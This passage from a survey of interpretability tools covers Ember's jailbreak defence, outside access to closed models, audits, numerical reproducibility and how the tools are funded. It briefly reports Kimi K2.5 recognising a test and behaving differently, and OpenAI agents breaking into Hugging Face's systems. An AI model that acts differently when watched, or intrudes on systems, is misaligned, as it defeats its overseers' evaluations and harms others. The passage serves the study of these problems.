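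At Ember's launch, Goodfire made two claims about practical uses. The first was that Ember could help defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Goodfire detected a jailbreak from the model's features and then turned up the feature for refusing. It tested this method on prompts from StrongREJECT, a public dataset, and claims that the method makes the model drastically more robust without affecting performance, latency or cost. The performance claim needs the most evidence, because a model that refuses every request is also hard to jailbreak.

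The second use was classification. A decision tree that used only three features of Llama 3.1 8B, including "business expansion", classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy. A tree this small is easy to follow, but its accuracy is hard to judge without a simple baseline, such as always guessing the most common sentiment.

*Mind the coherence gap* describes a small independent test from January 2025. Its author spent about a week comparing Auto Steer with plain prompting on 10 goals, such as "be professional", with 30 prompts for each. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 for behaviour and coherence. Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and changed the behaviour less than prompting did. Combining the two changed the behaviour most but still lowered coherence. On the 70-billion-parameter model, asking Llama to choose three features from a list of ten worked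 better than Auto Steer. The author calls the numbers "directional", and Goodfire has since updated its software. The result is nevertheless consistent with AxBench.

Goodfire reported that some features in the preview steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar did almost nothing, possibly because the model builds up a concept over several layers and an edit at one layer changes only part of it. Suppressing a behaviour often required editing several features at once, because the SAE had learned near-duplicates. Goodfire also removed features it considered harmful. Together with dead features, these made up about 30% of the dictionary for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.5% of the one for the 70-billion-parameter model. Safety researchers, who were the most likely to need the removed features, could request access to the full set.

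### What is left of Ember

Goodfire deprecated its SAE demo and API in February 2026. A study that used Auto Steer is now hard to repeat because the tool selected features on Goodfire's servers.

The dictionaries are still available on Hugging Face, where Goodfire released them in January 2025 with *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. They cover the residual stream at layer 19 of the 8B model, with an average of 91 active latents, and at layer 50 of the 70B model, with an average of 121. In earlier tests, Goodfire had found that training on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of chatbot conversations, gave better features for steering a chat model than training on web text. The Goodfire model card referred users to Ember for the labels.

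Neuronpedia has since filled most of the gap. In November 2025 it added Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, generated labels for it and enabled steering, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. Neuronpedia had launched its own hosted API for mechanistic interpretability nine months before Ember, which Goodfire advertised as the first.

As Neuronpedia's *Steering* explains, each request returns the model's normal answer alongside the steered one. Users can upload their own steering vectors, which makes it possible to compare a latent with a difference between averages on the same model. They can also choose between three methods. Suppose the steering vector has length 1, the activation's component along it is 2.6, and the user sets the strength to 2:

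| Method | What the strength does | New component |
|---|---|---|
| Simple additive (the default) | adds to the component | 4.6 |
| Orthogonal decomposition | multiplies the component | 5.2 |
| Projection cap | sets a maximum | 2 |

The same strength can therefore amplify a concept or suppress it, so a paper has to report the method along with the strength. Neuronpedia allows 240 steering requests an hour, so repeating one arm of the *Mind the coherence gap* test, with its 300 prompts, would take about an hour and a quarter. Neuronpedia's documented steering options include no equivalent of Auto Steer or of Ember's conditional edits.

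Ember had no obvious commercial rival, and Goodfire has moved on to a different kind of product. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises Silico, a platform for debugging and training models that includes an AI agent for running experiments. Verdantix, an analyst firm, lists it as software for macOS, with a version that companies can run on their own infrastructure. Silico users need access to the model's weights, so most people can't use it on ChatGPT or Gemini, as the MIT Technology Review article *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* points out. In the same article, Leonard Bereska, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, considers Silico useful but objects to Goodfire calling the work engineering, saying that "in reality, they are adding precision to the alchemy."

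### Levels of access to a closed model

For a closed model, what an outsider can study depends on which operations the company allows. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, list about twenty forms of access. The main levels are:

| Access | What a researcher can do | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | send prompts and read the answers | how close the model came to answering differently |
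| Output probabilities | measure how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John" | which parts of the model produced the preference |
| Fine-tuning | train the model on new examples and see, for instance, whether it stops refusing harmful requests | where in the model the change happened |
| Activations and gradients | train probes and dictionaries, patch and steer | the parameters |
| Full weights | run any experiment on a private machine | the training data and checkpoints |

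A company doesn't have to offer these kinds of access in order, so it could sell fine-tuning but hide the probabilities. Bucknall and Trager also distinguish between inspecting activations and modifying them. Probing only requires inspection, but activation patching requires both, so a service that returned activations but didn't let users change them would rule out most of the causal tests that interpretability researchers rely on.

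Bucknall and Trager interviewed researchers and reviewed published papers to find out what kind of access to models safety research needs. Some researchers had dropped projects on behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. Others ran experiments but couldn't explain the results because they didn't know how the company had built or trained the model. Access to the model's text output was enough for most evaluations of capabilities and safety, preferably with some fine-tuning first. Interpretability was among the areas that needed the most access.

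Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies build a "research API" for trusted outsiders. This is a form of structured access, in which people use a model through a controlled service meant to prevent misuse and copying. The core features would be output logits, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, versions that stay available after newer models come out, families of related models, and more information about training. Access to activations isn't on the list, so a company could adopt the whole proposal without giving interpretability researchers access to a model's internals. Bucknall and Trager say access to activations may become more important if interpretability produces reliable, standardised tests, but the researchers they interviewed disagreed about how likely that was.

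### Whether an audit needs more than text

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger case for access to internals. An auditor who can only exchange text with a model has to find its failures by trying prompts. With gradients, the auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, and search much more efficiently. Internal access also allows fine-tuning and interpretability work. Casper and colleagues argue separately for access to information about the model's development, such as its training data and the company's own test results, because it helps auditors decide what to test. They also want auditors to disclose their level of access, so that readers can judge how much weight to give an audit that finds no problems.

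*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends text access as the minimum for any audit because it lets auditors query a system as often as they like, works on any architecture, and gives results that are faithful to how the system behaves. The paper warns that overly broad access could harm a company's competitive position or help attackers find weaknesses. Its case for text access is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since text access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

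A model may recognise a test, as Kimi K2.5 did, and behave differently. An auditor who sees only a closed model's text therefore can't easily tell whether its good behaviour in a test would continue in ordinary use.

Companies can respond that interpretability isn't yet reliable enough to justify the risk, and the benchmarks in the previous section partly support this. An auditor who trusts a badly labelled latent could report that a model is doing something it isn't. However, this objection doesn't apply to gradient-based attacks or fine-tuning, because their results are text that anyone can check. A company that offered only those would still give auditors much more access than a public API does.

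### Theft, confidentiality and a limit on downloads

Theft is the most serious concern, since a company can't recall weights once someone copies them. Access to activations also reveals trade secrets, because even the shape of the residual stream shows the model's width. Providing this access also costs money, since engineers have to add hooks to a fast production server and maintain them.

Confidentiality matters to outsiders too. An evaluator may not want the company to see its test questions because they could end up in training data. A business that fine-tunes a model may not want to hand its data to a potential competitor.

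In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) proposes that a neutral third party host the closed model and let researchers run nnsight code on it, as they do on NDIF. The host could also limit the total data that leaves its servers, so that stealing a large model would take months or years and be easy to notice.

Under a hypothetical limit of 10 gigabytes of downloads a day across all users, copying the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take 200 days, since they take up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The limit wouldn't affect a patching experiment that returns one logit difference, which is only a few bytes. But the activations that Goodfire collected from Kimi K2 Thinking to train one SAE came to 33 terabytes, which would take about nine years to download. Researchers would have to train SAEs on the host's machines and download only the trained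 SAEs.

The limit protects against copying the weights, but a user could still learn other secrets from small amounts of data. Like NDIF, the host would also have to run users' Python code safely. Bau presented closed models as a later stage, after large open models, and NDIF still offers only open models.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has worked with AI company staff, evaluators and security experts on the security of outside access to closed models. *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) covers evaluation companies and independent researchers who test these models before or after release. Its first recommendation is that security concerns shouldn't hinder evaluations that are critical to safety.

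### What outsiders received in 2025 and 2026

Outside evaluators usually have limited access, little technical information and not much time. A few have agreements with the companies that give them more access than the public gets. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, as The Next Web reported in September 2026. A month earlier, METR, an independent evaluator, had published an investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems that July. METR studied the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other. An ordinary customer couldn't have done either study. But both studies examined what models wrote and did, which didn't require access to activations.

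In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to be embedded in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to hosting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator working inside a company could examine activations without any weights leaving the company's servers, which would address much of the concern about theft. But a pledge to host evaluators doesn't by itself include access to model internals. An evaluator could work there for months and see only prompts, answers and documents, so the terms of each agreement will matter more than the evaluator's location.

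Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives regulators legal powers that don't depend on a company's goodwill. The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether a company complies with the law when the information it has supplied isn't enough. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. These powers have applied since August 2026. The wording seems broad enough to cover activations, but it doesn't mention them, and a company could argue that an API is sufficient.

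The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, also calls for them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it doesn't specify what that means in practice. Neither the Code nor Article 92 gives an ordinary academic the right to study a closed model.

### Open models as a substitute

Companies often publish their interpretability methods in a form that works on open-weight models. The public versions of Anthropic's attribution graphs and Natural Language Autoencoders, for example, work on models such as Gemma and Llama. Outsiders can check whether such a method works in general, but not what Anthropic reports about Claude.

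They also work with weaker models. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days later, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 the previous November. These scores have wide margins of error, and the margins for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap.

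Four months probably understates the lag in the abilities that worry safety researchers most. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for so easily, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that problems with the companies hosting open models may have lowered some of those models' scores on the private benchmarks.

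The gap between outsiders and a company's own staff is even wider, because staff can use a model before its release. *Model access for third-parties* warns that this gap could grow and argues that closing it should be a top priority for outside safety researchers. It is mainly concerned with letting these researchers use the best models for their own work, which wouldn't require access to the models' internals.

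Researchers who depend on published dictionaries may be further behind than any of these estimates suggest. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B covers a model from December 2024, and training one for a newer model takes time and money. If a behaviour first appears in the newest closed models, outsiders may have to wait months for an open model that shows it, and longer for the tools to study it. The open model might also produce the behaviour in a different way. Studying an open model also can't show what happened in a particular incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face. To find out what was happening inside the agents that carried it out, researchers would need the activations of OpenAI's own models.

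## Numerical accuracy and reproducibility

Researchers need to know whether the activations a tool reports are correct, because two tools can report different values for the same model, prompt and hook point. The difference may come from rounding, a bug, or the tools expressing the same computation in different forms.

Numerical accuracy depends largely on whose code runs the model. baukit, pyvene and nnterp normally run HF Transformers' code, as does nnsight unless the user chooses vLLM. TransformerBridge also runs it, but recomputes some attention steps itself. HookedTransformer runs its own version of each model. vLLM-Lens and interp-engine usually run vLLM's code, which also reimplements the models, in this case for speed. These faster tools therefore bring back the risk of numerical differences from the original that TransformerLens development had aimed to avoid.

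Most developers treat HF Transformers as the reference, but it has bugs too. The version 4.54.0 release notes, in NewReleases' *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, list a fix for an attention precision problem in Qwen2.5-VL. Matching its outputs is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a tool is correct.

### How rounding hides small effects

Computers store each value with a fixed number of binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Large models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a huge range with few significant digits:

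| Format | Gap between 1 and 2 | Gap between 256 and 512 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.00000012 | 0.00003 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0078 | 2 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |

Suppose one entry of the residual stream is 300 and the next layer adds 0.75. The bfloat16 numbers nearest to 300.75 are 300 and 302, so the computer rounds the sum back to 300. If eight layers in a row each add 0.75, the entry is still 300. A researcher who saves the eight contributions and adds them up gets 6, and so expects 306. A steering vector that adds 0.5 to the entry would also have no effect on it. Few entries are this large, but the massive activations described earlier are among them.

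The example also shows that the order of addition matters, which is why the same model can give different results on the same prompt. Fast attention routines add partial results in a different order from the plain "eager" code. According to TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, the largest difference between TransformerBridge and Hugging Face in float32 is typically below 0.00005 with eager attention and below 0.0005 with PyTorch's faster routine. In bfloat16, differences of up to 0.01 are normal.

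Batching has a similar effect, because a GPU may use a different routine for 32 prompts than for one. NVIDIA's *Add New Models* warns that batches of more than one prompt sometimes produce larger errors. An inference server constantly changes its batches, so repeating a request can give slightly different activations.

Quantisation saves memory by storing weights in fewer bits, which changes the model itself. A weight of 0.34 might become 0.3 because the format has no closer value, and running the rest of the calculation at high precision won't restore the original value. Activations from a quantised model are correct for that model, but a probe or dictionary trained on the original model may work less well on them.

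Rounding error is harmless when the effect under study is much larger. An error of 0.01 doesn't matter when a patch changes a logit difference by 4, but it does when the change is only 0.02. Rounding can also alter generated text when two tokens are nearly tied, because a tiny error can switch which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

Small bugs can look like rounding errors. To tell them apart, TransformerLens recommends running both versions of the model in float64, which has 29 more binary digits of precision than float32. Rounding differences then shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while differences caused by bugs stay about the same size.

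### Different numbers for the same computation

Some differences are deliberate. HookedTransformer's folding and centring change a model's activations but not its predictions, and a researcher who knows the rule can convert the original activations to match.

Inference servers also reorganise the computation, and their names for components can be misleading. The University of Washington's *Ekka* (2026) describes a tool that uses AI agents to find silent errors in vLLM by comparing it with Hugging Face Transformers. The agents first have to work out which parts correspond. Both libraries have a module called `RotaryEmbedding`, which deals with token positions, but Hugging Face's version only calculates the sines and cosines for a rotation, while vLLM's applies the rotation. Matching these modules by name and comparing their outputs would show a large difference even when there is no bug.

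### The Transformers 4.54 error

The change in version 4.54 of HF Transformers, when some layers began to return a bare tensor instead of a tuple, shows how a correct model can give a wrong result. Take a batch of eight prompts, each 20 tokens long, through Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 entries. The table shows what the same code gave before and after the change:

| Code in a hook | Before 4.54 | From 4.54 |
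|---|---|---|
| `output` | tuple holding a tensor of shape (8, 20, 4096) | tensor of shape (8, 20, 4096) |
| `output[0]` | (8, 20, 4096), all the prompts | (20, 4096), the first prompt only |
| `output[0].reshape(-1, 4096)` | 160 vectors | 20 vectors |
| `output[0][:, -1]` | (8, 4096), the last token of each prompt | (20,), one entry from each token of the first prompt |

The last line would probably cause a crash later in the script, but the others might not. Suppose a hook steers the model with `output[0].add_(v)`, which adds the vector `v` at every token. In the old version this steers all eight prompts, but in the new one it steers only the first, and Python raises no error because the shapes still fit. If steered prompts get French answers 80% of the time and unsteered prompts never do, the measured rate would drop to 10%, and the researcher might conclude that the vector is weak.

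A quick test could easily miss this. With a single prompt in the batch, the hook steers correctly in both versions.

The release notes list six breaking changes, but not the layers' new return type. The closest entry is under "Refactors", where Hugging Face explains that it has moved the code for returning attention weights and hidden states out of the model files. The change made no difference to most users, who never look at what a single layer returns. Dumas reports that nnterp's tests caught it on the first day.

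### Errors in rewritten models

A rewritten model can also compute the wrong values. TransformerLens gives people who write adapters a list of the usual causes. Embeddings that are wrong from the first layer suggest a missing scaling step, which Gemma models need. If the queries, keys and values are close to Hugging Face's but the logits are off everywhere, the position encoding settings are probably wrong.

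Another cause is a missing soft cap. Gemma 2 limits its logits with

$$\ell' = c\,\tanh(\ell/c), \qquad c = 30$$

The cap reduces a logit of 5 to 4.95 and a logit of 30 to 22.8, so code that omits it gets small logits almost right and large ones badly wrong. Because the cap never changes the order of the logits, this code would pass a test that only compared top predictions, even though the probabilities and any logit difference between two likely tokens would be wrong.

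To find a bug like this, TransformerLens recommends comparing the two versions layer by layer until the first point where they disagree, starting with a one-token prompt, where most adapter bugs already appear. One token isn't enough to test the position encoding, though, because the token can only attend to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever the encoding does.

vLLM has had serious errors of its own. The research paper on the University of Washington tool, *Ekka*, describes one that cut Gemma 3's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, by nearly 30%. The server gave no warning and the answers still looked plausible, so developers spent months misdiagnosing it. An interpretability tool built on that server would have reported the activations of a damaged Gemma.

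### Mistakes with the start-of-text token

Even a correct model can be given the wrong input. TransformerLens adds a start token to GPT-2 prompts by default and nnsight doesn't, so token positions differ by one between the two libraries. If a researcher moved the Mary-and-John experiment from TransformerLens to nnsight without changing the position, the script would patch the word "gave" instead of the second name. It would still run normally and produce a believable score.

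Chat models make this harder because the template that formats a conversation often already includes the start token, so tokenizing the result in the usual way can add a second one. According to TransformerLens, these rules can differ between models with the same architecture, so copying a related model's settings isn't safe. When a model matches Hugging Face numerically but generates poor text, TransformerLens suggests checking the tokenizer first.

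The start token also affects averages. Its activations can be far larger than any others in the prompt, so a mean that includes it may mostly describe that one token.

### What each test suite can miss

The main defences against these errors compare different things:

| | TransformerLens | nnterp | interp-engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for comparison | HF Transformers and HookedTransformer | basic rules, such as attention weights that sum to 1 | HF Transformers and other interpretability engines |
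| When it runs | when contributors verify a model | whenever a user loads a model | periodically, on more than 50 models |
| Main weakness | covers a selection of models | can't detect wrong values of the right shape | can't detect errors that the engines share |

TransformerLens has the most detailed test suite. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module*, the suite compares the bridge first with the raw Hugging Face model, then with HookedTransformer, both with and without weight processing. Finally, it uses GPT-2 to check whether the model's text is legible. The legibility test is weak because a model with a small error can still write fluently. The numerical tests use one standard text unless the tester supplies another, so they could miss a fault that appears only in long documents.

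Coverage is the larger problem. By default, the suite picks the ten most downloaded unverified models for each architecture, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models module*. Comparing a model with Hugging Face's version requires two copies in memory, which take up 64 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model in float32 and 560 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. Testers can save memory by switching to bfloat16, but the comparison then has to allow for far more rounding. They can also leave out the Hugging Face copy, but this skips the most important check.

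nnterp runs Hugging Face's code, so a numerical comparison is less necessary. Its advantage is that the tests run on users' machines, with their installed package versions. A model that passed TransformerLens's test suite could break after a later update, and only rerunning the tests would reveal the problem. nnterp also warns users if nobody has tested it with their versions of nnsight and Hugging Face Transformers.

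Dumas claims on the package page that nnterp ensures "perfect compatibility" with Hugging Face's models, but the documentation page *Model Validation & Testing* warns that renaming modules could change behaviour in some edge cases. It also warns that a model may modify its attention weights after nnterp reads them, in which case the weights nnterp reads would pass every test but would not be the ones the model uses.

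**interp-engine** has the broadest comparison. Lin reports that it uncovered several incorrect outputs in other engines, which Lin helped to fix. This is good evidence that such comparisons are worthwhile. The announcement doesn't name the engines, so their users can't tell from it whether their old results were affected. The engines also aren't fully independent, so several could agree on a wrong answer if they copied a mistake from the same original code. Lin publishes the comparison scripts, so others can repeat the tests on their own hardware.

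None of these suites can tell that a researcher has chosen the wrong token, or the wrong hook point with the right shape.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Findings can fail to reproduce even when the activations are correct. Delisle and Tan found, using TopK SAEs on GPT-2, that an SAE's most important-looking latents can change with the random seed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a popular account of the field, lists disagreement between different teams' maps of the same model as one reason enthusiasm had faded by 2024–2025.

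How much the choice of SAE matters depends on the claim. Suppose one SAE has a latent for French cooking, and another has separate latents for France and for cooking. Whether a researcher concludes that the model has a French-cooking feature then depends on which SAE they downloaded, but the claim that an activation contains information about France can be tested with either SAE, or with a probe instead.

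Evaluation settings can also make a good replication look like a failure. One researcher tested somebody else's SAEs for GPT-2 Small and got reconstruction losses that differed from the published ones. The original figures came from texts of 128 tokens, while the new test used texts of any length. Limiting the test to 128 tokens reproduced the original results. The same researcher's SAEs for Pythia-70M didn't have this problem, perhaps because their training texts varied in length or because Pythia encodes positions differently.

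### The Jacobian Lens on GPT-2

The failed replication of Anthropic's Jacobian Lens raises the separate question of whether a method that works on one model should work on another. The replication's author, a self-described beginner, compared the Jacobian Lens with the older logit lens on GPT-2. The main test used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model would predict next. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium.

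The author checked that the two lenses are identical when $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, as they should be. The author also checked the gradients against the effects of small direct changes to the network. This second check had to run in float64 because GPT-2's late activations are so large that the effects of these changes disappeared in float32.

The test favours the logit lens, because the Jacobian Lens is also meant to pick up words that the model may say later. A second, fairer test at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small used each of the next five tokens in the text, but the Jacobian Lens again did worse than the logit lens.

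The first matrices came from only 30 texts, compared with about 1,000 in Anthropic's work. Using 150 texts made little difference. Ignoring the first 32 tokens of each text when fitting the matrices helped much more, improving the average rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still performed much better.

A lens can get a good rank without extracting any information from the activation, because common tokens are often a reasonable guess. This explains a false success for the Jacobian Lens, which performed best at seven of 11 layers when the author kept only the largest 1% of each matrix's entries. Across all 60 prompts, it had only nine different top words, all of them filler such as commas.

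Other researchers have had more success with larger models. Neel Nanda, whose commentary appears in a collection by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, independently replicated some of Anthropic's findings on an open-weight model. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* mentions replications of many key results on Qwen3.6-27B. These replications don't directly address the GPT-2 result, and both could be right. The logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2, so the new lens may have had little to correct.

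The GPT-2 result counts against a comment on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* that calls the Jacobian Lens "a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens". Nobody has established for which model sizes or families it is an upgrade. jspace, an open replication project, has published matrices for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each fitted on 1,000 prompts. Running the GPT-2 tests with those matrices would be an easy way to find out more.

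### A checklist for a trustworthy experiment

1. Record the exact model revision, library versions, numerical precision, attention routine and batch size.
2. Print the tokens with their positions, and look for a missing or doubled start token.
3. Print the shape of every saved activation, using at least two prompts.
4. Compare the unmodified model's logits with Hugging Face's. If they differ slightly, repeat the comparison in float64 on a model small enough to fit.
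5. Replace an activation with itself, which should change nothing. Then try a patch with a known answer, such as one at the start of the first layer that should turn the corrupted run into the clean one.
6. Repeat the experiment with another batch size or attention routine, and check that the effect is much larger than the variation.
7. For a claim about a latent, look for it in a dictionary trained with another seed, and compare its effect with that of a random direction of the same length.
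8. Read the individual outputs behind a good average score.

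## Who maintains and pays for the tools

For most of the tools, one or two people have to rerun these checks whenever a library changes. Their funding comes from small donations, grants, a federal award, or companies that could lose interest. Nearly all the code is free to copy, so a project rarely disappears, but without a maintainer it soon stops working with new models.

### Four maintainers of TransformerLens

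Joseph Bloom succeeded Neel Nanda as maintainer of TransformerLens, according to an old page for the package. In March 2024 Bloom asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience, to take over. Meyer started part time in April and found contributions that had long gone unanswered. He merged about 30 of them, from about 20 people, in the first month, but there were still many reported problems that nobody had dealt with.

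In 2025 Meyer asked for $10,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, to work on TransformerBridge for two months. He also asked for $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would have let him manage the library for the rest of the year. One supporter commented that more than 500 public code repositories relied on the library. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, funded the two months and disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit.

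Meyer wrote in a later update that full-time development had funding "through the end of the year", but he didn't name the donor. TransformerLens 3 was in beta by then and covered about 90% of what people did with the old version. The finished version was released in April 2026, after Meyer had stepped back. Jonah Larson, who had worked with Meyer on other projects and began contributing in autumn 2025, became primary maintainer in February 2026. Larson doesn't say whether money had anything to do with the change, and the 3.0 announcement doesn't name a funder.

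The last two handovers came about through personal contacts. Bloom raised the idea with Meyer in conversation, and Meyer introduced Larson to the library. This has worked so far, but it depends on each maintainer knowing a suitable successor when they need to leave.

### Decode Research and its donors

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, was working full time on Neuronpedia by early 2024. *Announcing Neuronpedia* mentions one year of funding from the Long Term Future Fund, a grant-maker concerned with risks to humanity's future. The Neuronpedia home page now also lists Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters. Relying on several donors is safer than relying on a single one-year grant, though the page doesn't show how much each gives or for how long.

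Decode Research also supports SAELens, which Bloom and Chanin maintain (*SAELens*, 2024). On its donations page, *Decode*, it asks the public to support both Neuronpedia and SAELens. The page lists one donor, David Chanin, so public donations are probably a minor source of money. If the money ran out, others could set up their own copy of Neuronpedia from its code and public datasets, but they would need to pay for the servers.

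### NDIF's award from the National Science Foundation

NDIF has much more money than the other independent projects. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* reports that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded Northeastern University $9 million. The award runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. NSF commits the money in stages, starting with $1.6 million and reaching a total of $6.2 million by August 2025.

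Spread evenly, the award comes to $2.25 million a year, while Meyer's request comes to $60,000 a year for his own time. The two aren't directly comparable, because Northeastern has to build a national service and the nnsight library, and train researchers around the country. Still, the difference is large given how many projects rely on TransformerLens.

NDIF also depends on DeltaAI, a cluster at the University of Illinois, for its GPUs. It uses the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers computing time, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes plans to turn that programme into a "durable public asset". Those plans could help NDIF keep its hardware after April 2028, but they don't guarantee pay for its engineers.

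If the service closed, someone studying Llama 3.1 8B could remove `remote=True` from the code and continue on a single large GPU, but someone studying Llama 3.1 405B would need access to a cluster.

### Tools that began inside companies

A finished dictionary needs little maintenance. Gemma Scope will work with Gemma 2 as long as people can download both, but it becomes less useful as researchers move to newer models. Few groups can afford to train a replacement on the same scale. Google DeepMind trained one for Gemma 3, even though it had lowered the priority of basic SAE research. The SAEs that Neuronpedia lists for Gemma 4 come from Chanin, who also supplied sets for Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 7B.

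Several projects rely on the same few people. Chanin maintains SAELens, trains dictionaries and audits the benchmarks that test them. Bloom has maintained both TransformerLens and SAELens and helped direct Neuronpedia.

Michael Hanna has continued to work on circuit-tracer since the Anthropic fellowship that produced it. According to an early 2026 update from Neuronpedia, he has added more tests and support for any transformer model, though someone still has to train the transcoders the tool depends on.

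| Project | Maintainer | Funder | Licence | Main dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Jonah Larson | donors in 2025; none named for 2026 | MIT | HF Transformers |
| Neuronpedia | Johnny Lin | grant-makers and Anthropic | MIT | GPU servers |
| SAELens | Joseph Bloom and David Chanin | Decode Research's donors | MIT | TransformerLens and Hugging Face's hosting |
| nnsight and NDIF | David Bau's group at Northeastern | NSF, until April 2028 | MIT for nnsight | DeltaAI for the hosted models |
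| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Google | CC BY 4.0 | DeepMind's interest in SAEs |
| circuit-tracer | Michael Hanna and others | Anthropic, for the original work | MIT | public transcoders |
| Lucid | none | formerly Google | Apache 2.0 | TensorFlow 1 |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive software licences, and CC BY 4.0 is a similar one for data and documents. All three let other people copy and change the work, so a new maintainer wouldn't need the old one's permission.

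### What happened to Lucid

Nobody at Google took over Lucid after its authors moved on. It ran on TensorFlow 1, the first version of Google's machine-learning library, and Google never released a version of Lucid for TensorFlow 2. Many users ran Lucid's example notebooks in Colab, Google's online notebook service, but the unmodified notebooks stopped working there when Colab dropped TensorFlow 1 in 2022. People can still read the articles written with Lucid because the images are saved in them, but repeating the experiments requires old software or another library. An independent developer had already rewritten much of Lucid for PyTorch under the name Lucent.

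TransformerLens is retiring HookedTransformer more gradually. But according to its *AGENTS.md*, a set of rules for AI coding agents, the old class's end-to-end tests are switched off, so changes to it need extra care. Anyone who only wants to reproduce an old result is probably better off installing the version they originally used.

### The costs that keep coming back

To add a TransformerLens adapter for a new architecture, a contributor has to read the model's source code, match its parts to the library's and test the result on up to five models, though the library's *Contributing* page calls writing an adapter "mostly bookkeeping". TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains that people can now publish an adapter in their own package, which was one of Meyer's ideas in 2024. This saves the maintainers work, but the package's author then has to do the testing.

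TransformerLens wraps Hugging Face's models instead of rewriting them, so its adapters depend on code that other people maintain. According to the project's rules for agents, every minor release of HF Transformers can break the adapters, and contributors should "expect real breakages" when they raise the required version.

Tools built on inference servers have the same problem. *vLLM-Lens* reports that vLLM's plug-in system isn't well documented. Goodfire made its own copy of an inference server to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, and kept its changes "surgical". Anyone who maintains such a copy has to reapply and test each change after an update.

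Neuronpedia moved many of its models to nnsight, then announced in August 2026 that interp-engine would run all its production work. This gives Lin more control, but also an engine to maintain. Lin expects to keep it up to date because Neuronpedia relies on it, and that reliance is a better reason to expect continued maintenance than a general promise to users.

A service like Neuronpedia or NDIF spends money or GPU time for every hour that it keeps a model loaded, while a library costs its maintainers almost nothing when nobody is using it. Faster software helps, and Lin reports that interp-engine lets Neuronpedia host larger models and raise its usage limits.

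**User support.** Meyer answered questions on Slack, and Larson offers calls to anyone with a critical bug. interp-engine has a chatbot that answers questions about its documentation, but a maintainer still has to deal with the bugs people find.

### Hugging Face and its sale to Nvidia

Nearly all of these tools depend on Hugging Face for the Transformers library and for hosting the models and dictionaries.

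In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. The price includes up to about $1 billion in equity for employees who stay, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. The deal had not closed by late November, when The Straits Times' *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia* included it in a list of government inquiries into the company. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

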